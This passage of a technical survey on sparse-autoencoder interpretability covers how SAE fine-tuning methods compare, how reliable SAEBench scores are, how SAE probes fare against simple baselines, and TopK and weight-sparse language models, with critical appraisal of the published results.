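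Google DeepMind published no measured gain from fine-tuning the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. The technical paper doesn't give the value of β, the number of tokens, a list of the fine-tuned SAEs or their loss before and after. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the sparsity penalties and other training choices but doesn't mention fine-tuning. The download page for one chat model's SAEs, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, sorts them by site, width and sparsity but doesn't mark any as fine-tuned on the model's output. Someone who measures a small loss gap on one of these SAEs can't easily tell whether fine-tuning contributed to it. Gemma Scope 2 shows that a large laboratory found the method practical, but the evidence that it works still comes mainly from Karvonen's experiments.

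### Choosing between the three methods

The compute figures in this table are estimates for one SAE with 16,384 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They cover only the training that uses the model's output.

| Method | What changes | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | The SAE, from the start | 500 million | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | Can't shuffle or reuse stored activations |
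| LoRA on the language model | The model, around a fixed SAE | 15 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | Explains an adapted model; with ReLU or JumpReLU, only layers after the SAE can safely change |
| Short fine-tune | The SAE, at the end | 25 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | Failed to converge at 20 active latents; can't shuffle activations in the final stage |

LoRA and the short fine-tune both need an SAE that has already been trained to minimize reconstruction error. Training one on 475 million tokens would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even including this training, the short fine-tune needs about a third as much compute as end-to-end training.

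For a single SAE with 40 or more active latents, the short fine-tune is a good default. LoRA is still useful when the latents already have labels that must stay exactly valid, provided the adapters are placed only after the SAE. LoRA is also the only method tested with several SAEs spliced in together, since Karvonen tested them one at a time. At 20 active latents, full end-to-end training gave a lower loss than the short fine-tune, though a longer fine-tune might match it.

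## Testing whether a smaller loss gap makes features more useful

A small loss gap shows that an SAE preserves most of what a model needs to predict text, but not that its latents are useful for other tasks, such as detecting a concept or changing one behaviour without disturbing others. Researchers have tested several of these uses directly and found that lower loss brings small, uneven gains, and that on some tasks SAEs do no better than much simpler methods.

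### What SAEBench tests

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight evaluations and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. One evaluation is loss recovered. Another measures whether suppressing latents can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The other six ask more specific questions about the latents:

| Test | Example |
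|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Can a single latent tell positive product reviews from negative ones? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | A classifier meant to recognise professions has also learned to rely on gender. Does deleting the gender latents make it better at recognising professions? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting the latents for nurses harm a classifier for nurses but not the classifiers for other professions? |
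| Automated labelling | Given only a latent's label, can a language model pick out the new passages that activate it? |
| Absorption | Does the latent for words starting with S stay silent on some of those words? |
| RAVEL | Can changing latents make the model place Paris in Japan while it still expects Parisians to speak French? |

Absorption is a side effect of training for sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for pigs and one for mammals activates both whenever a text mentions a pig. It can activate only one by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. The reconstruction is just as good, but the latent labeled "mammal" no longer activates on pigs.

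Of these six tests, only RAVEL runs the rest of the language model on the SAE's reconstruction. Sparse probing, labelling and absorption need only the activations and the latents. SCR and TPP add the reconstruction error back after deleting latents, so only the deletion affects the result. A method that lowers the loss gap can therefore improve most SAEBench scores only if it also changes which latents activate, how strongly they activate, or their directions.

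### How much the scores vary by chance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. For sparse probing with one latent, the standard deviation was 0.009. If two SAEs are tested once each, their scores would need to differ by about 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035 to be reliably different at the usual 95% level. The multiplier is large because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of that noise.

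The threshold varied widely between tests. It was 0.004 for RAVEL's overall score and 0.016 for automated labelling. For SCR it was 0.031 with ten latents deleted and 0.086 with 500. For TPP with 50 latents deleted it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

Besides being noisy, SCR and TPP can rank worse SAEs above better ones. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, so an untrained SAE would look better than a trained one. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, which made it possible to measure each SAE's true quality. With ten latents deleted, a perfect decomposition scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 SAEs. With 500 deleted, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores with ten latents deleted had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs' directions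 matched the true ones.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the tasks it should be able to track. But with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, so those scores barely distinguished SAEs that still differed considerably in quality.

Closely related SAEs are the hardest to tell apart. Chanin compared four variants of one design, each trained with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's overall score and two settings of a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. On standard sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. A small advantage in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

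### LoRA adaptation on SAEBench

Chen and colleagues ran SAEBench on a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with and without LoRA adapters on the language model. The thresholds in the last column come from Chanin's Gemma Scope SAE, so they are only a rough guide here.

| Test | Without adapters | With adapters | Change | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, best score | 0.448 | 0.526 | +0.078 | 0.031 to 0.086 |
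| TPP, best score | 0.372 | 0.412 | +0.040 | 0.039 to 0.083 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | +0.028 | 0.035 |
| Automated labelling | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 | +0.005 | – |

The best SCR and TPP scores are each the highest across different numbers of deleted latents. Averaged over those numbers, SCR rose by 0.025 and TPP by 0.034. So the two largest gains are on the two least trustworthy tests, and the gain in sparse probing could be due to chance. If both evaluations used the same random seed, some of the noise would cancel and smaller differences would be more meaningful. Even so, these results are only weak evidence that adaptation makes latents more useful.

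The five tests also don't measure the reduction in loss that adaptation is meant to provide. They depend only on the activations at the SAE's layer, so adapters placed only after the SAE would leave the scores unchanged, however much they reduced the loss. The scores in the table could change only because Chen and colleagues put adapters in every layer, including those before the SAE.

General benchmarks come closer to measuring the repair, because the whole model runs with the SAE in place. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 49.3% on its own, 44.2% with the SAE and 45.8% with the SAE and adapters, so the adapters recovered 1.6 of the 5.1 points lost. However, adding them without the SAE also raised the score, to 50.0%, so part of the gain may come from the extra fine-tuning. The evidence is clearer for the 9-billion-parameter model. Its adapters raised the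 score from 64.2% to 65.7% with the SAE but lowered it from 70.0% to 68.8% without the SAE, which suggests that they repaired some of the damage.

### A steering test on four latents

Steering means changing a model's activations to make some kinds of output more likely. Chen and colleagues did this by increasing the activation along one latent's direction. They chose latents for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and measured how much steering raised the likelihood of 500 passages about each topic. They also measured the effect on unrelated text, such as recipes and legal writing, which well-targeted steering should barely affect.

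The table shows the increase in likelihood from steering in the adapted model minus the increase in the original. On this scale, 0 to 100 covers the range of likelihoods before steering. The margins are 90% confidence intervals.

| Latent | Passages on the topic | Unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.86 ± 0.82 | −0.84 ± 0.43 |
| San Francisco | 0.97 ± 0.76 | 0.06 ± 0.20 |
| Donald Trump | 2.50 ± 0.56 | 0.20 ± 0.40 |
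| Covid-19 | 0.44 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |

All four effects are in the right direction, but only the Donald Trump latent shows a clear improvement of more than one point out of 100. The other three effects are less than a point. With the more common 95% interval, the margin for machine learning would grow to about 0.98, and the interval would include zero. Four hand-picked latents are too few to represent a dictionary of thousands, and the test did not compare steering through latents with simpler ways to change the output.

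### The short fine-tune and end-to-end training

When Karvonen ran SAEBench on SAEs before and after the short fine-tune, the results depended on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Better after fine-tuning | Worse after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR |
| TopK | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

The changes were large for ReLU SAEs but smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct less accurately and suffer from shrinkage. That explanation fits the RAVEL results, since RAVEL is the only test in which the model runs on the reconstruction. But it doesn't explain why RAVEL scores got worse for TopK SAEs, whose loss also improved.

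SCR and TPP are unreliable, so the mixed results on them are weak evidence about the fine-tune. The RAVEL results deserve more weight. On RAVEL, the fine-tune improved scores for one type of SAE and worsened them for the other. Someone planning to edit facts through a TopK SAE therefore has no good reason to expect the fine-tune to help.

End-to-end SAEs lagged on tests including RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. Unshuffled text now looks less likely to be the cause, because raising the batch size from 2 passages to 32 during a fine-tune barely changed the scores, although Karvonen did not repeat the test for full end-to-end training. Another possibility, for which there is no direct evidence yet, is that these SAEs represent the model's computation more faithfully, but in a form that doesn't score well on tests built around human concepts.

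### Loss and usefulness across SAE designs

The wider SAEBench results also suggest that a smaller loss gap does not always mean more useful features. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so a small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone before the others add detail. Karvonen and colleagues found that these SAEs recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight evaluations: SCR, TPP, absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The last three results are better evidence than the first two that a design can be more useful even when it is less accurate.

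Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved both loss recovered and automated labelling. It worsened feature absorption in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SAEs of every width were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones were probably further from convergence, and longer training might change the comparison.

The best number of active latents also depends on the use. More active latents improved reconstruction and RAVEL scores and reduced absorption, but fewer often made latents easier for people to understand. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise.

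### SAEs against simple probes

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether adding an SAE helps someone who already has ordinary tools. They tested this on probing, which means training a small classifier to detect something from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

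Their SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the results. This procedure avoids the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test set.

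With plenty of balanced data from Gemma 2 9B, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help most in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might prevent a probe from learning irrelevant patterns. They tried four:

- **Little data**, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
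- **Unbalanced classes**, with positive examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Wrong labels**, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Changed test data**, such as text in another language, for eight of the tasks.

SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of them. When the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression on the activations, partly because they relied on irrelevant latents. For example, a probe for the phrase "living room" included a latent automatically labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Removing the less relevant latents improved the results on two of the three datasets examined.

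Peng and colleagues explain the average result by noting that an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. A smaller loss gap should reduce this disadvantage but can't reverse it. The probing results only partly fit this explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, while wider dictionaries made little difference, even though both changes reduce the loss gap.

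Other comparisons also favour simple methods. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, covers 500 concepts. Peng and colleagues report that four alternatives, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat SAEs at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language. A direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same calculation on SAE latents. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

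Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar negative result in 2025, on a probing task relevant to safety, and said it would give SAE research lower priority. But it kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

### Random baselines

Another way to test an SAE is to compare it with one that could not have learned much. Besides the SAEs with a random encoder or decoder, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, includes a version whose decoder directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the results on Gemma 2 2B:

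| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated labelling | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the others are for BatchTopK, at various sparsity levels. The sparse probing result is the most damaging, because single latents from an SAE with entirely random decoder directions matched known concepts as well as those from a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

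The baselines are only partly random, however. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and sparse probing depends only on that. The "near random" decoder can also learn a lot, because each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows a similarity of about 0.6 with some other, useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are the stricter test, and they did clearly worse on variance explained and RAVEL.

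The same paper shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known features, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct width and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

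*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines SAEs trained on the activations of transformers with random, untrained weights. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, automated scores were similar for trained and random models in several of the settings tested. This can happen because a random transformer still gives different words different activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a particular word, and a labelling model can describe that latent correctly even though the label describes the text rather than anything the transformer has learned.

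### Whether clear labels predict good steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they compared the automated labelling score with a steering score from AxBench. The steering score is high only if the output includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently.

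The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between label clarity and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with clearer labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, with about 50 active latents and was indistinguishable from zero at 160 or more.

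Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed how confident the model was about the next token. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best existing selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. Choosing the right latents may therefore matter more for steering than choosing an SAE with better labels. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether SAEs with smaller loss gaps steer better, so that question remains open beyond Chen and colleagues' four latents.

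Successful steering is also limited evidence about how a model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where the edited direction had two parts. One tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer by a route that the unedited model never used.

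### The case for discovery and for circuits

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. Probing for basketball players and steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge both start from a known target, and many methods work well in that case. SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because they produce a list of candidate concepts without needing labels.

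One example is finding out what makes people click on news headlines. A probe can test whether headlines about protests get more clicks, but only if someone thinks of protests first. An SAE trained on headlines produced latents for protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions, among many others, and a researcher can check which predict clicks. Another example is finding out what a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

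The argument is a convincing explanation of why an SAE can be useful even though it performs worse than logistic regression. The evidence for it is limited to a few successful applications, without broad comparisons with other ways to generate candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to discovery when they used SAEs to find irrelevant patterns and labelling errors in datasets. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple alternatives gave similar results.

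A smaller loss gap also matters much more for the poem example than for the headline example. A claim about what the model represents while writing a poem depends on the SAE being faithful to the model. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that protests attract clicks, they can confirm it with new headlines, even if the SAE represents the language model badly.

A smaller loss gap may matter most for tracing circuits, where smaller reconstruction errors should leave less of the computation in error nodes. This is the main practical argument for reducing the gap, and Chen and colleagues and Karvonen both make it. The expectation is reasonable, but neither tested it, and it still has no experimental support. A direct test would trace the same behaviours with ordinary and fine-tuned SAEs, measure how much of each circuit still passes through the reconstruction errors, and check the results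 by intervening in the original model.

### A checklist for judging an SAE

1. **Start from the intended use.** Detecting a known concept, discovering new ones and tracing a circuit need different tests.
2. **Check the loss gap and KL divergence in nats**, along with L0, dictionary width, layer and test text.
3. **Try a simple method first.** For a known concept, use logistic regression on the activations or a prompt, with the same data.
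4. **Compare with random baselines**, including an SAE with a frozen decoder and, for claims about what the model has learned, an SAE trained on a random model.
5. **Test labels on new text**, including near misses that should not activate the latent.
6. **Keep the reconstruction error when editing a latent**, so that the result reflects only the edit, and measure the effects on unrelated behaviour.
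7. **Repeat the training and the tests with several random seeds.** Prefer RAVEL and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing to SCR and TPP, and disregard differences smaller than the noise.

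## Training models that are sparse from the start

Developers can build sparsity into a language model during training, so that its neurons or weights are easier to interpret without an SAE. Researchers then study the neurons or weights themselves, so there is no reconstruction error. However, the sparse model may predict text less accurately than an ordinary model of the same size, or need far more compute to match it.

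### Early attempts

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function for MLP layers. It multiplies each neuron's input by a weight. When one input is much larger than the rest, its weight is close to one and the other weights are close to zero, so inputs of 4, 1 and 0 become about 3.75, 0.05 and 0. With SoLU, more neurons appeared to have a clear meaning, but Elhage and colleagues warned that the change might be hiding other features.

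Codebook features, which Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman introduced in 2023, replace an activation with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list. Each vector is either present or absent, so unlike an SAE latent, it has no strength to interpret.

In 2024, Peter Lai and Stefan Heimersheim trained small language models together with their SAEs, adding the SAEs' losses to the model's own. The added losses favor activations that a sparse dictionary can reconstruct. Some reconstruction error remains, and the model has to be trained from scratch. LoRA instead adapts a finished model with a tiny fraction of the compute.

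### How TopK language models work

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained a model that needs no separate autoencoder. At the end of most layers, the model keeps the 64 largest entries of the activation and sets the rest to zero. Each entry then plays the role of a latent in a TopK SAE, and researchers examine the same sparse activation that the next layer receives.

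The model starts out dense, because standard training methods suit dense models. If f(x) is the full activation, the layer passes on

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(f(x))

The 64 largest entries always pass unchanged. The others are multiplied by α, so an entry of 0.8 passes as 0.4 when α is 0.5. The setting α falls from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training.

The last two layers stay dense. In an 8-layer model with 1,024 entries per activation, perplexity was 19.40 with every layer sparse, 17.06 with one dense layer at the end and 16.13 with two, compared with 14.67 for the ordinary model. The dense layers are harder to interpret, so anyone studying the final steps of a prediction would still need another method, such as an SAE.

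### The price of sparse activations

Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The largest had about a billion parameters and 2,048 entries per activation. Its perplexity on held-out text was 11.63, compared with 9.33 for a dense model of the same width and depth. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so its loss was higher by ln(11.63/9.33), or about 0.22 nats.

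Making 22 layers sparse at once increased the loss by 0.22 nats, slightly less than Delisle and Tan added to Pythia-6.9B's loss by splicing in a single SAE. The models and texts differ, but the increase is modest for that many layers.

However, a TopK model's lower performance is permanent, while an SAE can be removed after the analysis. The performance gap also grows with depth. At a width of 2,048, it was 0.09 nats for 8 layers, 0.17 for 16 and 0.22 for 24. The 24-layer TopK model predicted worse than the 8-layer dense model, which had a perplexity of 11.22 and needs roughly a third of the compute to train.

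Allowing more active entries recovers only part of the lost performance. Sparse training raised the loss of the 8-layer, 1,024-wide model by 0.25 nats with 8 active entries, 0.09 with 64 and 0.07 with 512, half of all entries. Some of the increase therefore seems to have another cause, perhaps a function such as ReLU that also removes negative values.

Widening the activation helps more. With 64 active entries, perplexity in 8-layer models fell from 16.13 at a width of 1,024 to 12.32 at 2,048 and 10.16 at 4,096, but doubling the width again brought no improvement. The wider models are also larger, so these figures do not show that a model of a given size can be made sparse without raising its perplexity.

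The accuracy results are worse than the paper's summary suggests. Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy as "largely on par with the baseline" and the differences for the largest model as just a few points. These are that model's results:

| Test | Dense model | TopK model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 38.8% | 35.1% | near 0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 64.1% | 32.6% | about 25% |
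| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 29.5% | 21.4% | about 25% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (the likeliest continuation) | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |

On ARC-Easy, the dense model scored 64.06% and the sparse model scored 32.62%, losing about four fifths of the dense model's advantage over guessing. The drop on HellaSwag is almost as large. The two models score about the same on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but the dense model itself barely beats guessing on those tests. Among the tests where the dense model clearly beats guessing, only LAMBADA supports the claim that the sparse model performs on par with it.

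Higher perplexity alone doesn't explain the ARC-Easy result. The smallest dense model had a much higher perplexity, 14.67, but still answered 50% of the questions correctly. The TopK models may perform poorly on text unlike their training data. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the largest TopK model's perplexity was 21.98, almost twice the dense model's 11.73.

Some accuracy figures in the paper's additional experiments look like copying errors. For example, the 8-layer model with 128 active entries has exactly the same six accuracies as the dense model, although their perplexities differ. The perplexities are the safer guide to the effects of k and the number of dense layers.

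### Whether the sparse neurons are easier to read

To measure how selective a neuron is, Takahashi and colleagues calculated its average response to each token in the vocabulary and took the entropy of the resulting distribution. A neuron that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to all 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10.4. In the 24-layer models, the sparse layers averaged between 6 and 7, while the early layers of the dense models averaged about 9.4. An entropy of 6.5 corresponds to responding equally to about 670 tokens, and 9.4 to about 12,000.

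This is weak evidence that the neurons represent concepts, because a neuron that is zero on most tokens will tend to have low entropy whether or not the tokens it responds to have anything in common. The TopK models also did better on a second measure, based on how similar those tokens are in meaning. But both comparisons are with the neurons of a dense model, which were already known to be hard to interpret. Comparing TopK neurons with the latents of an SAE trained on the dense model would better test whether they can replace SAEs.

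The steering results are suggestive, but they come from a handful of hand-picked examples. After the prompt "Once upon a time", strengthening a neuron for numbers produced a string of number words, and strengthening one for history produced text about the Romans and the Greeks. Strengthening a neuron labelled "work" produced repetitive sentences about power plants and engines. The neurons clearly affected the output, although the text often became incoherent.

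Researchers can also follow one neuron through training, which is a more distinctive advantage. The "work" neuron, entry 894 of the activation, responded selectively to the word only in the lower layers during the first thousand steps, and later in nearly all layers. Such tracking is difficult with SAEs, because those trained on different checkpoints may learn different latents.

A TopK model's dictionary is only as wide as its activation. With 2,048 entries, it has an eighth as many components per layer as a small Gemma Scope SAE. If the text contains more concepts than the model's dictionary has entries, the model has to leave some out or represent them with combinations of neurons.

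### Keeping most weights at zero

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, thousands of small weights can still connect it to others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. (Leo Gao also led the company's earlier work on scaling SAEs.) Each training step works as follows:

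1. Update all the weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Lower that fraction gradually, from 100% at the start to the target halfway through training.

A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if an update moves it further from zero than the smallest weight that was kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 keeps about 4,200 of its 4.2 million entries. The models also set three quarters of their activations to zero, both inside each block and where blocks read from and write to the residual stream.

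One component, a separate table, remains dense. It adjusts the probability of each possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. The table is also easy to interpret.

Most of the models had eight layers and were trained on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code, which OpenAI generated with its own language models. Their vocabulary had only 2,048 tokens and most could process only 256 tokens at a time, so they are far from general-purpose language models.

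### Finding smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct token depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

The goal for each task was to find the smallest circuit that could perform it. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a block reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The nodes to keep are learned, and every other node is fixed at its average activation. The target was usually a task loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

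The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, which is evidence that the model uses them.

Part of this difference arises because the search removes nodes rather than individual edges, so a dense circuit keeps every connection between its surviving nodes, including negligible ones. Connecting ten inputs to ten neurons takes 100 edges in a dense model but far fewer in a sparse one. Pruning edges directly would give a fairer comparison, and Gao and colleagues consider it the better method.

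The detailed examples are more convincing. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron activates on either kind of opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

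In the circuit for nested lists, the model estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict an error on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

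The researchers studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of one person's time. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work. Fixing unused nodes at their averages is also a lenient test. In early experiments, replacing them with other values they take on ordinary code was a much harder one.

### Why sparse weights take so much compute

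Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. If that ratio held for larger models, training a weight-sparse model to match Gemma 2 9B would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B itself. Google produced the whole Gemma Scope collection of sparse autoencoders with about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

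Removing 99.9% of the weights does not reduce compute proportionally, because graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose ones, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix make poor use of the faster units. Each training step also calculates updates for all the zeroed weights, because any of them might become nonzero again. Many neurons die during training, which wastes capacity.

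Better software could reduce the compute needed, but Gao and colleagues expect that scattered sparse weights will always be less efficient than dense ones, even on specialised hardware. They say these models are unlikely ever to match frontier systems. They hope instead to build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3, a system from 2020, and to look for the same kinds of circuits in stronger dense models.

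Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, because the connections can go in more places. So far, these gains have not extended to models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

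### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model that can't match a useful dense model might still help explain it. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. Each attention and MLP block has a bridge before it, with an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. Each bridge therefore works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's own activations.

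Besides predicting text, the sparse model and the bridges train on two goals:

- **Translation.** The encoder's output should match the sparse model's activation at the same point, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
- **Switching models partway.** A run that starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other should give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original dense model.

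The switching goal matters because two models' activations could translate well even if the models use them differently. With L blocks, there are 2ᴸ ways to choose a model for each block. To keep training manageable, Gao and colleagues use only the runs that switch once.

They tested bridges on a four-layer dense model in two experiments. In the first, they found the entry in the sparse model that records which quotation mark opened a string and changed it from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed an entry that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model responded in the expected direction but less strongly.

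The experiments show that an edit found in the sparse model can control a related behaviour in the dense one. They don't establish that the two models share a circuit, because the bridge could carry the right change between different computations. End-to-end SAEs have the same weakness, although the sparse and dense models have less freedom to differ because they must agree at every block. Training a sparse partner for a large model would also take a great deal of compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

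### Splitting finished weights into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried to get sparse connections without training a sparse model. They approximate a weight matrix W of a finished model by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Given an input h, they choose A and B to make the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

small over a sample of real activations, subject to a fixed budget of nonzero entries. There is no exact way to solve this quickly, so their algorithm improves A and B in turn.

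Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. A unit that reads two entries and writes to two others has four edges. A component from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, would usually have 3,840 edges for a 768 by 3,072 matrix.

When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time, their method matched the accuracy of transcoders using less than 1% as much data. Their method starts from the model's weights, while a transcoder has to learn from examples, which helps explain the difference. At equal accuracy, the circuits they extracted also typically had fewer edges. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, several Qwen2.5 models and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

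They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors built up across layers, so they fine-tuned the nonzero values to predict text. As with LoRA, the circuits are therefore those of the fine-tuned model, not the original GPT-2 small.

Sparse factors also don't make the neurons easier to interpret. The product AB approximates the original matrix, so its inputs and outputs are the same activation entries, each of which still has several meanings. Training a weight-sparse transformer can produce clearer neurons because it adjusts all the weights together. Finding sparse factors takes much less compute and simplifies the connections, but a short list of edges between unclear neurons may still be hard to understand.

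### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

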